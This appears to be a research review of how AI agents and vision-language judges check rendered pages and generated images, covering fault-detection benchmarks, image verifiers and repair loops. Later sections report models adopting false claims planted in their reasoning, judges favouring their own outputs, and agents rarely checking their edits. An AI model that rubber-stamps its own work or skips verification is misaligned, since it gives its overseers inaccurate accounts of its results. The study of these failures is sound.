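In an earlier attempt, the researchers added 2,592 real screenshots to the training data, all labelled clean. The resulting model learned to treat real screenshots as clean and flagged none of the faulty ones in a later test. Training data with planted faults therefore also needs to include real pages, both with and without faults.

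ProofJudge also costs only about $0.04 per 1,000 pages, compared with $4.42 for Argon, so Sun and colleagues tried it as a first filter. When gpt-6.1-sol checked only the 42% of pages that ProofJudge had flagged, its false-alarm rate fell from 38% to 1% on clean real screens and from 36% to 4% on clean generated pages. Its recall also fell, from 37% to 28%, because requiring two checkers to agree loses any fault that either one misses.

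### Why other tests give different scores

Several other tests cover overlapping or cut-off content, and their scores range from near chance to almost perfect. Tian and colleagues validated the judge for their slide system, ReDeck, by asking GPT-5.4 whether each of 150 slides had any of four named faults. Two people had labelled the slides independently and settled their disagreements before seeing the model's answers. Sun and colleagues also ran their judges on 600 real Android screenshots from OwlEye, a 2020 project on display faults. The judges only had to give a verdict on each screenshot as a whole.

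*Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (Mao, Fang et al., 2026) uses multiple-choice questions about app screens. *AeSlides* (Pan, Hu et al., 2026) uses GPT-5.2 to score slides from 0 to 5 for problems such as colliding elements. *UI-Lens* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2026) tests ten models on 4,759 annotated pages from Chinese apps. *Proactive Detection of GUI Defects in Multi-Window Scenarios via Multimodal Reasoning* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) trains a model to check Android apps in split-screen and folded windows.

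| Test and fault | Judge | Required answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OwlEye, any display fault | Gemini 4 Argon | Verdict on the page | Recall 96%, false alarms 28% |
| Tian and colleagues, overlap | GPT-5.4 | Verdict on each named fault | Recall 78%, false alarms 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, text overlap | Trained 32-billion-parameter model | Fault type and numbered elements | Recall 81%, precision 79% |
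| Mao and colleagues, covered text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | One of two or three options | 65% correct |
| Pan and colleagues, collisions | GPT-5.2 | Score from 0 to 5 | F1 0.43 |
| Xiang and colleagues, text overflow | Average of ten models | Description and rough location | F1 0.20 |
| Sun and colleagues, text layout | Gemini 4 Argon | A box around each fault | Recall 47%, false alarms 32% |

The OwlEye result is the best evidence that judging whether a screen is faulty is easier than drawing boxes around the faults, because Argon received the same prompt as in the main *ScreenProof* test. It flagged 96% of the faulty Android screens but boxed only about 40% of the planted faults. The images explain part of the difference, since a missing picture or a "null" in place of a price is easier to spot than a slightly different corner. The scoring also contributes, because a judge that flags a faulty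 page for the wrong reason gets full credit for a verdict but none for a box. gpt-6.1-sol flagged every faulty screen in OwlEye but also 63% of the normal ones, so some of its correct verdicts were probably luck.

If an agent only needs to know whether a page is safe to send, only the verdict matters. A pass from Argon was strong evidence that a screen had no fault, since it multiplied the odds of a fault by about 0.06 (0.04/0.72). A pass from ProofJudge, which looked best in the main test, was weaker evidence here. It multiplied the odds by 0.39, because ProofJudge missed 29% of the faulty screens. Across 21 judges and variants, the rate of false alarms on clean real screens in *ScreenProof* predicted the rate on OwlEye well, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation for F1 was only 0.58.

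Naming the faults also helps, because it specifies what the model should look for and what it should ignore. The slide judge's recall was 84% for cut-off text, 89% for elements outside the slide and 80% for cropped images, with false alarm rates of 7–11%. Overlap was the hardest of the four faults for the model, and the two human raters also agreed least about it. If one slide in five has an overlap, a slide that the judge passes still has about a 6% chance of having one. However, these are mostly obvious faults on simple slides, and the test had no category for letters that touch or lines that are too close together.

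### How rare faults lower F1

The F1 of 0.43 in *AeSlides* can't be compared directly with the 0.80 that Tian and colleagues report for overlap, because F1 depends on how many slides have the fault. Random guessing finds half of the faults, and its precision equals the share p of faulty slides, so its F1 is p / (p + 0.5). Pan and colleagues report an F1 of 0.13 for guessing, which means only about 7% of their slides had a collision. The rates reported for the ReDeck sample imply that about 40% of its slides had an overlap.

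On a set with so few collisions, the precision of a judge with GPT-5.4's 78% recall and 12% false-alarm rate would fall to about 34% and its F1 to 0.48, close to GPT-5.2's score. The two judges may therefore be about equally good. They also looked for slightly different defects, because *AeSlides* also counts an element that sticks out of its container or off the slide as a "collision". For an agent whose slides are mostly sound, the lower precision is a more realistic estimate of the share of its alarms that will be right.

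### When naming the fault is not enough

Telling a model which fault to look for doesn't guarantee that it will detect the fault accurately. According to the supplement to *UI-Lens* (2026), each prompt covered one kind of fault and listed what to report and what to ignore. For text overflow, the model had to check only text in a visible container, such as a button, and ignore watermarks and text inside videos. It had to describe each fault and give its rough location, such as the top left. Even so, the average F1 was 20% for text overflow and 31% for overlapping containers, scores that Xiang and colleagues call near random.

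These pages are much busier than a typical slide, and many of their overlaps and truncations are intentional. Viewers' comments float across videos, pop-ups cover lists, and a row of cards may be cut off at the edge to show that it scrolls. A model has to detect these features and distinguish the intended ones from faults. An agent that made the page has an advantage because it can compare the page with its intended design. F1 would also be low if each fault were rare, for the reason above.

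The multiple-choice results are similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, was right 65% of the time when asked whether a speech bubble covered text, and 55% when asked whether one covered a button. Each question has two or three options, so guessing scores about 40% across the benchmark. Mao and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters, again without changing its vision encoder, and it scored 79% for text and 88% for buttons. Training on the exact fault made more difference than model size, as it did for ProofJudge.

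### Giving the checker a list of elements

Zhang and colleagues gave their judge a screenshot with a numbered box around each important element, along with a list of each element's type, text and coordinates. The model could therefore compare positions as numbers and identify an element by its number instead of drawing a box. Among layout faults, it was best at finding elements that cover one another, with a recall of 87%, compared with 81% for overlapping text and 72% for truncated text. One likely reason is that coordinates can show when one element covers another, whereas the list may give a label's full text even if the screen cuts it off. A simpler object detector that used only the image had a slightly higher F1 score on truncated text.

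The reported recall figures may be too high. In split-screen and folded windows, the researchers counted 1,526 text overlaps, and their system detected 859. That would be a recall of at most 56%, not the reported 81%. The two counts may cover different things, but there is the same discrepancy for truncation and covered elements.

The study's other finding, which doesn't depend on the judge, is that switching from full-screen to split-screen and folded windows across 50 apps raised the number of truncated texts from 1,242 to 3,528 and the number of covered elements from 414 to 1,224. A page that passes at one width may fail at another, so an agent should capture it at every width the page's users are likely to have.

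### Repairing what the checker finds

In the *ScreenProof* repair test, the fixer did best when given the true finding. Without a hint, it repaired just as many faults (95%) but altered 12% of the clean pages. With Argon's findings, which were often wrong, it repaired only 55% of the faults. It also changed something outside the fault on 11% of the faulty pages, which it never did without a hint.

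Argon was more useful when Sun and colleagues used it only to choose which pages to send to the fixer, without passing on its findings. Argon sent 56% of the pages, and the fixer repaired 72% of all the faults while altering 10% of the clean pages. The cost per 1,000 pages fell from about $80 to $49. An agent that has the code may therefore do better if it responds to a reviewer's finding by inspecting the page again instead of acting on the finding as written.

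The 95% figure probably doesn't apply to text faults. All 85 faults were in the corner radius, accent colour or surface of one element, and the correct value was visible in its neighbours. Text that overflows has no single correct repair, because the agent can shorten it, shrink it or enlarge its container, and each choice affects the rest of the layout.

The fixer may also have found the faults by reading the code. Sun and colleagues discarded a first run because the way they had written the faults made them obvious, so the fixer found them as often without a hint as with the true finding. They then hid each fault among the ordinary style rules, but the fixer again repaired as many faults without the true finding as with it. They acknowledge that a stray rule may still stand out. The test is therefore better evidence that an agent can repair a style fault given the code than that it can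 see one on the screen.

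## Checking generated images against their instructions

An agent that draws a slide in code can compare a doubtful label with the coordinates in its own file, but an image model outputs only pixels. Suppose an agent asks an image model for a café front with a sign reading COFFEE, three red chairs to the left of the door and no cars. The picture has no text string for the sign and no list of chairs, so a program cannot look up the spelling or the number of chairs. Text-recognition software and object detectors can help, but they also work from the pixels and can misread them. The agent cannot get a sharper view by rendering the picture again, as it could with a page, because smudged letters in the image stay smudged at any size.

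In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) prefers pictures that a model defines in code because they are easier to edit. He had Gemini 4 Neon write a poster as SVG, a text format for drawings. The model worked in AI Studio, which doesn't display SVGs, so it couldn't see that some text was too long for its frame, and Willison had to send it screenshots. A renderer would have let the model see the poster itself. An agent can always view a generated image, but it has no code from which to measure the image's elements.

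### How FOCUS tests a judge

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCUS, a benchmark that tests whether a VLM judge responds to known errors inserted into good outputs. It covers 40 kinds of error, with 1,726 cases where the output is a text about an image and 2,363 where it is a generated image.

For the generated images, the researchers had Gemini 3 Pro Image draw a picture for each of 750 prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote an instruction for inserting one error, and the image model edited the picture to match. Human annotators compared the edited pictures with the originals and kept 1,844 edits that introduced a subtle but real error. They threw out edits that were too obvious or made no sense, and set aside 519 harmless ones, which changed the picture without contradicting the prompt.

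Four judges, all at their highest reasoning setting, assessed the images in three ways. In single scoring, the judge scores one image from 1 to 5, and a miss means the faulty image got the same score as the original. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of the two images, and a miss means it didn't pick only the original. In reference-guided scoring, the judge is told that the original is the model answer, and a miss means it gave the faulty image full marks. Some prompts also required a separate verdict on each of several aspects, such as accuracy, completeness and image quality.

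| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image, overall score | 46.2% | 53.6% | 53.1% | 54.8% |
| One image, score per aspect | 33.0% | 34.0% | 42.2% | 46.5% |
| Two images, overall choice | 31.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% | 32.8% |
| Two images, choice per aspect | 17.7% | 24.4% | 23.6% | 25.9% |
| Scored against the original | 21.7% | 30.0% | 27.9% | 27.8% |

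The judges missed about half of the errors when they gave one image an overall score, and about a quarter when they compared two images aspect by aspect. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with most methods, perhaps partly because it had written the instructions for the errors. A general scoring guide without separate aspects hardly helped, and it raised Claude's miss rate in single scoring to 56.3%. Some of the gain from separate aspects may be noise. An error counts as missed only if every relevant score stays the same, so using more scores gives more chances for one to change.

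### Why two images are easier to judge than one

A five-point scale is coarse, so a judge may notice that one letter on the sign is wrong and still give the picture a 4. When choosing between two pictures, the judge needs only a slight preference. Comparison also makes the error easier to find, because it is the main difference between two nearly identical pictures. The judge doesn't have to locate the error to choose correctly, which may be why models do better on these comparisons than on the ActiveVision tasks that require a list of every difference.

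An agent with a single draft can't make this comparison. In FOCUS, the second image is a correct version of the same scene, and an agent that already had one could output that instead. A second draft from the image model would differ from the first throughout and might also have errors.

Even the single-score results overstate how well such an agent can check its own image. FOCUS measures whether the faulty image and the correct one get different scores. An agent with only one draft can't make that comparison, so if its draft gets 4 out of 5, a correct version might have got either 4 or 5.

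The same problem limits the use of references. Khan and colleagues also replaced the reference with a picture that was correct but looked different. Gemini's miss rate fell from 21.7% to 16.5% and Qwen's from 27.8% to 17.3%. They conclude that varied references help image judges. But the judges were asked how closely the image matched the reference, so they may have withheld full marks merely because the pictures looked different.

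### Reactions to harmless edits

The harmless edits show whether the judges respond to errors or to any change in the picture. The next table gives the share of images that each judge reacted to, either by changing a relevant score or by picking the original over the edited version.

| Judge | One image, real error | One image, harmless edit | Two images, real error | Two images, harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
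| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 56.7% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.0% | 57.0% | 75.6% | 88.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8% | 48.8% | 76.4% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 39.8% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

*Both methods use separate verdicts for each aspect.*

When comparing two images, all four judges reacted more often to harmless edits than to real errors, assuming the study counted both in the same way. Gemini failed to react to 17.7% of real errors and 14.2% of harmless edits, so the absence of a reaction multiplied the odds of a real error by 1.25. In a useful check, it would lower those odds. When Gemini scored images singly, the factor was 0.76, only slightly better than 1, which would mean no information. The judges could have called the two images equally good, but they seldom did.

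One possible reason is that any edit by an image model slightly damages the picture. The harmless edits may also have been easier to notice, since the annotators had removed the most obvious errors. Either way, the low miss rates for pairwise comparison show that judges favour unedited pictures, but are much weaker evidence that judges detect errors. When an agent has a judge compare a repaired draft with the original, the judge may therefore favour the original even if the repair worked.

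Judges can also be too strict about text. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of how well image models apply knowledge of the world, describes a picture of a character holding a nautical chart covered in letters such as "A U O D P M". The judge treated the letters as failed annotations, but the researchers regard them as decoration. An agent that acted on this verdict would redraw an acceptable image. Similar gibberish on the café sign would be a fault, however, so the request has to specify which text must be readable.

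### Which errors judges miss

FOCUS sorts the errors in generated images into four classes.

| Class | Examples | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Visual fidelity | Wrong object, extra chairs, wrong colour, cup under the table instead of on it | 510 |
| Scene coherence | Half-finished room, photographic people in a cartoon, clutter | 525 |
| Physical plausibility | Shadow pointing towards the light, dropped glass that stays whole | 477 |
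| Text rendering | COFFEE spelled COEFEE, STOP cut to STO, wrong warning symbol | 332 |

Whether they saw one image or two, judges missed violations of physical plausibility most often and errors of scene coherence least often. Errors in objects, counts, positions and text fell in between. Khan and colleagues suggest that physical errors take more reasoning to detect, while a half-finished or cluttered scene is obvious at a glance. For example, noticing that a shadow falls the wrong way requires working out where the light comes from.

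Text errors were particularly hard to catch when the judge scored an image against the original. A sign with one wrong letter matches the original almost entirely, so a judge that rates overall similarity may well give it full marks. Asking the judge to transcribe the sign avoids this.

### More reasoning and unused findings

Khan and colleagues reran the best single-image and two-image methods at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For scoring single generated images, medium effort worked best and high effort led to many misses. More effort generally worsened the results of pairwise comparison. The models' reasoning was hidden, so the cause is unknown. The main results all come from the highest setting, so some of the miss rates above might be lower with less reasoning.

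Judges sometimes named an error in their explanation but left the score unchanged. To find such cases, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the Gemini judge's explanations for any mention of a mistake. Counting these mentions as detections lowered the miss rate only slightly, and more for single scores than for comparisons. In most misses, then, the explanation mentioned no error. An agent can catch the few others without running the judge again by acting on the faults listed in the explanation and ignoring the score, though some of those faults will be false alarms.

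### Verifiers that mark the fault

General-purpose models get little training in this kind of checking, so several groups have trained models specifically for it. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025) introduced ViVerBench, a benchmark for verifying visual results, and OmniVerifier-7B, a 7-billion-parameter verifier. The verifier's training reward depended only on whether its true-or-false verdict was correct. A model can earn this reward by guessing, and a verdict of "false" doesn't show an image editor what to change.

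In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a verifier that also draws a box around the faulty region. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B and rewarded each box by its overlap with the true region. Training with boxes took about a fifth less time than training on written explanations, which a second model had to grade, and gave almost the same accuracy (67.1% against 67.0%).

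Zhang and colleagues also trained the verdict and the box separately. If the model earns the box reward only after a correct verdict, it learns little about location while its verdicts are still poor. They therefore used every image to train the verdict and a second copy of each faulty image to train the box. This raised overall accuracy to 68.0%.

| ViVerBench task | Before training | OmniVerifier-M1 |
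|---|---|---|
| Objects | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Attributes, such as colour | 69.0% | 73.3% |
| Spatial relations | 64.2% | 71.7% |
| Counting | 48.9% | 56.5% |
| Static physics | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Mazes | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| All 16 tasks | 65.4% | 68.0% |

The trained verifier is much better at checking whether objects are present, such as chairs in a café, than at checking how many there are. If the benchmark has as many true cases as false ones, the verifier is still close to guessing on counts, as are general-purpose models. Training made it slightly worse at static physics and mazes.

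The verifier guides a repair loop called M1-TTS. If it finds a mismatch between the image and the prompt, it outputs a box and a short command to add, delete or modify something. An image model makes the edit and the verifier checks again, until it passes the image or ten rounds are up. With GPT-Image-1.5, the loop raised the score on T2I-CoreBench, a benchmark of complex prompts, from 0.782 to 0.800, compared with 0.787 when the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B was the verifier. On WISE, which tests world knowledge, the score was 0.83 without the loop, 0.86 with the untrained verifier and 0.88 with the trained one. The weaker Qwen-Image, with a separate editor called RePlan, gained more on T2I-CoreBench, rising from 0.589 to 0.690.

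Extra rounds can't make up for a verifier that misses faults, because the loop stops as soon as the verifier passes an image. Suppose the verifier misses a fault 30% of the time and each edit repairs a fault half of the time. If the misses are independent, the share of faulty images that eventually pass with the fault still there is 0.3 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or 46%. This is more than the 30% that pass the first check, because after each failed edit the verifier may miss a fault it caught earlier.

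Huang, Du and Snoek (2026), in *Perturb, Repair, Verify*, tried to avoid the need for labelled faults. In their method, PROVE, one model changes a single detail in a correct caption, such as a colour or a count, and judges whether the altered caption fits the image. The same model then repairs the caption and judges it again. It earns rewards for altered captions that it wrongly accepts and for repaired captions that it accepts.

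Training with PROVE raised Qwen3.5-2B's average score on four sets of caption tests from 83.2% to 86.9%, with the largest gain (7.3 points) on a test of attributes and relations. But the errors in this training are all in the captions. The training examples include captions that give a chair the wrong colour, but no images of a chair with a missing leg or a sign with a malformed letter. Some of the tests also let the model choose between two captions, which is easier than judging one.

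### Choosing among several drafts

An agent that can't reliably judge a single draft can generate several and keep the best. *MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) does this with a single model that both generates and analyses images. The model generates four images for each prompt, tries to locate the requested objects in each, and keeps the image where it is most confident that it found them. It can also choose an image using the probability it assigns to the right answer when asked about each one.

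On GenEval, a text-to-image benchmark, choosing images by location confidence raised MODUS's score from 0.81 to 0.82, and adding the question-based signal raised it to 0.84. That is a small gain for generating four times as many images. BAGEL, the model MODUS was built from, scored 0.86 without any selection, so the self-check didn't fully recover what MODUS lost in the additional training.

The method also ranks drafts without establishing that any is correct. If all four café signs are misspelled, MODUS still keeps one. The model's confidence that it has found a chair is weak evidence that there are three, or that they are to the left of the door. Because the same model draws and checks the images, it may be confident about the mistakes it tends to make.

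### What image products state

When OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April, MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) reported that the model could double-check its output. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims ChatGPT Images 2.0 Can Think* (2026) says the image model analyzes tasks more deeply when used with a thinking or pro model, so double-checking may also require one. To rely on this check, an agent's developer would need to know what share of errors it catches and how often it flags correct details as wrong.

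OpenAI did measure recall for another check on finished images, which looks for content that violates its policies. In thinking mode, 464 of 6,944 test images violated the policies, and the check caught 357 of them (77%). In the ordinary mode, it caught 598 of 685 violating images (87%). This check isn't meant to find visual mistakes, so a harmless picture of a café with a misspelled sign should pass it.

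OpenAI promises more precise edits and better handling of complex layouts in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (September 2026), but the only checks it describes there are for harmful content. In *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 2026), it advertises 50% faster generation and more control over rounds of editing. Both updates make it easier to redraw a faulty image, but a person or a system must first notice the fault.

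## When the image contradicts what the agent believes it made

An agent that can read every label on its page may still miss an error because it already knows what the page should show. On the revenue slide, the North's label reads 4, but the agent remembers entering 4.2 million. It has to judge the slide by the label. If it goes by memory instead, it has failed to use the evidence, and a closer crop won't help.

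Tests on other people's pages can't measure whether a model's memory of what it made overrides what it sees, because the model has no such memory of those pages. A more direct test is to give a model a false belief about an image it can read and check whether it uses the image to correct that belief.

### A false sentence in the model's reasoning

In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) ran this test on ten open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the image stays in its context throughout. The researchers wrote the first sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue. In one case, a photo shows a tennis player in black shorts, the question asks what colour the shorts are, and the planted sentence says they are blue.

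The 3,000 questions are split equally among photos, statistical charts and mathematics problems printed as page images. The photo questions ask about the colour, material or state of an object. For charts, the false sentence misstates one plotted value, and for mathematics problems it misstates one printed quantity. Every false sentence implies a particular wrong answer, so the researchers could distinguish errors caused by the sentence from other errors.

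Each model also answered every question with no planted sentence, with a true one, and with a neutral promise to examine the image carefully. The main results cover only a model's *capable set*, the questions it answered correctly both unaided and after the true sentence. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly unaided and 78 of those correctly after the true sentence. If it gets 39 of the 78 right after the false sentence, its recovery rate is 50%. The other 22 questions don't count, because the model may be unable to see the answer.

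| Average of ten models | Photos | Charts | Printed mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct unaided, all questions | 81.7% | 86.8% | 95.3% |
| *Capable set only:* | | | |
| Correct after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Correct after the false sentence (recovery) | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Gave the wrong answer the sentence implied (adoption) | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

The neutral sentence did little harm, so the drop comes from what the false sentence claims. Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the drop either. On photo questions where a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 99%, average recovery was only 47.5%. On the 544 photo questions that all ten models could answer unaided, it was 56.5%.

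Lyu and colleagues suggest that charts and equations are easier because a false number often contradicts the printed evidence or leads to an odd result, while blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. Models recovered on 74% of chart questions about a printed value and 68% of those that required several steps. The North's label is closest to the first kind. But the chart questions directed models to the relevant value, and an agent checking a whole slide gets no such prompt.

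Models varied widely around these averages. Gemma-4-26B recovered on 84% of photos, 98.5% of charts and 99.7% of mathematics problems. ERNIE-4.5-VL, which has about as many parameters, recovered on 16%, 39% and 51%. Size helped somewhat within the Qwen3.5 family, where recovery on photos rose from 14% at 2 billion parameters to 37% at 4 billion, stayed there at 9 billion, and reached 50% at 35 billion. The study included no frontier models, but Gemma's results on charts and printed text are a reason to expect that some would do well.

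### Evidence in text and evidence in pixels

The models might stick to what they have written regardless of the evidence. To test this, the researchers replaced each image with text that contained the same fact: a description of the scene, a data table, or the original wording of the problem. They compared the image and text versions on questions that a model could answer in both forms.

| Recovery, average of ten models | Photos | Charts | Printed mathematics |
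|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence as an image | 50% | 69% | 78% |
| Evidence as text | 86% | 79% | 87% |

On photos, nine of the ten models recovered more often from text descriptions than from images. Qwen3.5-9B recovered 40% of the time from images and 95% from text. The descriptions weren't written to give the answer away, and some mention other objects in the false colour, such as a blue racket grip next to the black shorts. Of 500 descriptions checked, 110 included a clause the researchers had added about the relevant detail, and these made recovery easier. On the other 390, the gap between text and image was still 31 points.

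An agent could exploit this gap by using a separate model call, given the image but not the script, to copy out every label on the slide. It could then compare those labels with the data as text, for example by checking the string "4" against "4.2 million". No one in the study tried this, and it would work only if the transcription were right.

### How the claim is worded and where it stands

Recovery fell further when the planted sentence began with "Looking at the image". On 1,500 questions, this wording lowered recovery in 28 of 30 combinations of model and subject, by an average of 12 points on photos, 8 on charts and 24 on mathematics. Qwen3.6-35B's recovery on mathematics dropped from 85% to 43%. In one problem, the page shows 2⁸ = 4ˣ and the false sentence gives the exponent as 10. MiMo-VL-7B used the 8 from the page after the plain sentence, but used the 10 when the sentence began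 with "Looking at the image".

Agents write such sentences all the time. If an agent notes after its first screenshot that it has viewed the slide and all labels match, the note stays in its context for the rest of the task. The results from these models suggest that the note would make the agent less likely to catch a wrong label the next time it looks.

The researchers also moved the false sentence out of the reasoning and into the user's message. Average recovery on charts rose from 73% to 90%, but individual models changed in opposite directions. Kimi-VL-A3B's recovery rate on photos rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma's fell from 84% to 37% on photos and from 99.6% to 58% on mathematics. A model that reliably catches a false statement in its own reasoning may therefore still accept one in its prompt. This matters when someone asks a second model to review a page and passes on the author's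 assurance that the page is fine.

### The models look but do not question

One possible explanation is that a model stops using the image once it has settled on an answer. Lyu and colleagues tested this by measuring attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes. They replayed the recorded reasoning of four models and added up the attention on the image over the first 100 tokens after the false sentence.

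In all 12 combinations of model and subject, responses that adopted the false claim had at least 74% as much attention on the image as responses that recovered. The difference could be due to chance in nine combinations. In the other three, recovered responses had 30 to 36% more attention on the image. For photos with a known outline of the object, the researchers also compared attention inside and outside the outline. In MiMo-VL-7B, the queried object received 3.9 times as much attention per unit of area as the rest of the image when the model adopted the false claim, and 3.8 times as much when it recovered. The difference was larger in InternVL3.5-8B, where the object received 1.5 times as much when the model adopted the claim and 3.1 times as much when it recovered.

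Loss of attention is therefore not the main cause, although it may contribute in some models. Attention is a rough measure, since a model can attend to a region without extracting the right detail from it. When the researchers artificially increased attention to the image in two models, recovery changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points.

Two AI annotators, Claude and Gemini, labelled the written reasoning in 3,000 responses. Among responses that ended in the false answer, the model noted a conflict with the image in only 2% by Claude's labels and 7% by Gemini's. In more than half of the correct responses, the model used the true fact without mentioning the false one. Someone who reads an agent's log for signs of doubt will therefore miss many successful checks, and can't reliably tell from a lack of doubt whether the agent used the image.

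### Why a reminder over-corrects and training works better

To prompt the model to check, the researchers added "Let me check this condition against the image." directly after the planted sentence. Recovery on photos rose for all ten models, by about 8 points on average, but still reached only about 55%. On charts, ERNIE-4.5-VL gained 30 points, but Qwen3.6-35B lost 14.5.

The reminder also disrupted correct reasoning. When the planted sentence was true, models got only 89% of the chart questions right with the reminder, though they had answered all of them correctly without it. Some of that loss is chance, because models always miss a few answers on a second run, and they missed 4% of the chart questions even with the neutral sentence. On photos, models missed fewer answers with the reminder than with the neutral sentence, so the over-correction shows up mainly in charts and other problems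 with several steps.

One reason is that a generic reminder doesn't specify which steps to doubt, so the model starts to second-guess valid ones. The reminder can also distract the model from its task. In one chart question, Qwen3.6-35B confirmed that the planted sentence was true and then answered "True", although the question asked for the difference between two values. An agent reminded to check its slide could likewise change a correct label.

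Training worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned two models on examples in which the reasoning starts with a false sentence, checks it against the image and reaches the right answer. As a control, they trained copies of both models on the same questions with true sentences instead. The table shows recovery on other questions, averaged over the three subjects.

| Training | InternVL3.5-8B | MiMo-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B, "Looking at the image" | MiMo-VL-7B, "Looking at the image" |
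|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| Control, true sentences | 70% | 59% | 64% | 57% |
| Recovery from false sentences | 88% | 85% | 87% | 83% |

The training examples never used the first-person wording, so the models had learned more than a response to one phrase. They also kept more than 93% of their correct answers when the sentence was true. Lyu and colleagues argue that models see mostly consistent reasoning in ordinary training and so get little practice at rejecting their own earlier statements.

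Part of the advantage over the control arises because the control models more often ran out of room before giving an answer. Across all questions with the plain false sentence, counting only finished responses shrinks the advantage from 19 to 11 points for InternVL and from 25 to 14 for MiMo. The test also resembles the training, with one false sentence in the same position every time. It isn't known whether the trained models would catch a mistake they made themselves halfway through a long task. Someone who runs an agent on a commercial model usually can't train it this way.

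### Whether self-verification uses the image at all

An earlier study, *Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), removed the image during the check. Models with 2 to 7 billion parameters answered each question four or eight times, then picked the best of their own answers twice, once with the image and once with only the question and the answers. If a model used the image to verify, it should have chosen better with the image.

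The researchers' tables show that the image made no consistent difference to verification, a weaker result than their conclusion that the models verify better without it. The 20 comparisons cover five models trained with reinforcement learning, two sets of questions and the two numbers of answers. The image helped in nine, hurt in ten and made no difference in one. For example, VLAA-Thinker-7B scored 65.5% with the image and 58.2% without it on MathVista, a mixed set of visual mathematics questions, but 44.3% with it and 46.2% without it on geometry problems. The lack of a consistent benefit is still a problem for a visual check. The candidate answers may partly explain it, because they already contain what the model read from the image, and a verifier can compare those readings with one another.

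Choosing the most common answer beat the model's own choice with the image in 19 of the 20 comparisons. In some cases, the gap arose because models ignored the instruction and solved the problem again. Remarks such as "Wait, I made a mistake" did not reliably accompany better answers. These are small models from 2025, and current ones may verify better, but the experiment is easy to repeat. If an agent's judgment of its slide is just as accurate without the screenshot, the screenshot isn't contributing to that judgment.

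### Whether authorship itself matters

An agent's knowledge of its script is one reason to distrust its verdict. Another possible reason is that models favour their own work even without the script in context. Starting a fresh instance of the same model removes the script but not any such bias.

There is good evidence that models often fail to correct errors in their own text that they do correct when the errors come from outside. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measures this blind spot at 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models corrected more of their errors when a word such as "But" or "However" followed, so they had the necessary knowledge. The false sentences in *Seeing Is Not Checking* may therefore have been easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, because the researchers wrote them.

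The closest study on images, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), had 12 models each write a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photos and then score all 54,000 captions. A model may give its own captions high scores because they are good, so the study compared the 12 judges' scores for the same model's captions, after correcting for how generous each judge was overall. All 12 models scored their own captions higher than the average judge did. The effect was largest in InternVL2.5-8B, at 3.02 standard deviations.

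Koyama and colleagues suspect that a judge prefers wording it finds probable, and a model's own wording is always probable to that model. If they are right, the effect may not carry over to rendered pages, because a model looking at a slide sees fonts and boxes rather than the code it wrote. The model might still prefer the layouts it tends to produce, but none of these studies measured that.

Hiding who made the work would probably not help much. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of written medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%, although one would expect an increase, so the models evidently favour their own answers even without labels.

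Models can also be lenient for reasons unrelated to authorship. *VisJudge-Bench* (2025) describes a chaotic chart that people rated 1.67, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave it 3.08 and Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave it 3.67. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too harsh on a good dashboard, rating it 2.94 when people rated it 4.17. An agent that approves its own bad chart might therefore have approved the same chart from any source. To show that authorship affects the verdict, a study would have to compare several models' verdicts on the same pages, including pages the models made themselves. Such evidence is still missing for slides, web pages and generated pictures.

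### A reviewer with a fresh context

Whatever the cause, the usual remedy is to give the check to a reviewer that hasn't seen the agent's reasoning. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compared this with measures that use less compute, testing 17 designs on seven coding models, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The designs fall into four groups: an instruction at the start to run and view the finished work, reminders during the work, a demand for another check when the agent tries to stop, and a separate reviewer that reports faults for the agent to repair.

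Without prompting, the agents rarely checked their work after an edit. On command-line tasks, not visual ones, a recognisable check followed only 6.2 to 13.6% of editing turns before the next edit or the end of the run, depending on the model. These percentages are shares of editing turns, not runs, so an agent that edits ten times and tests once at the end would score 10%. The low rates are consistent with the skipped audits in *VISTA*.

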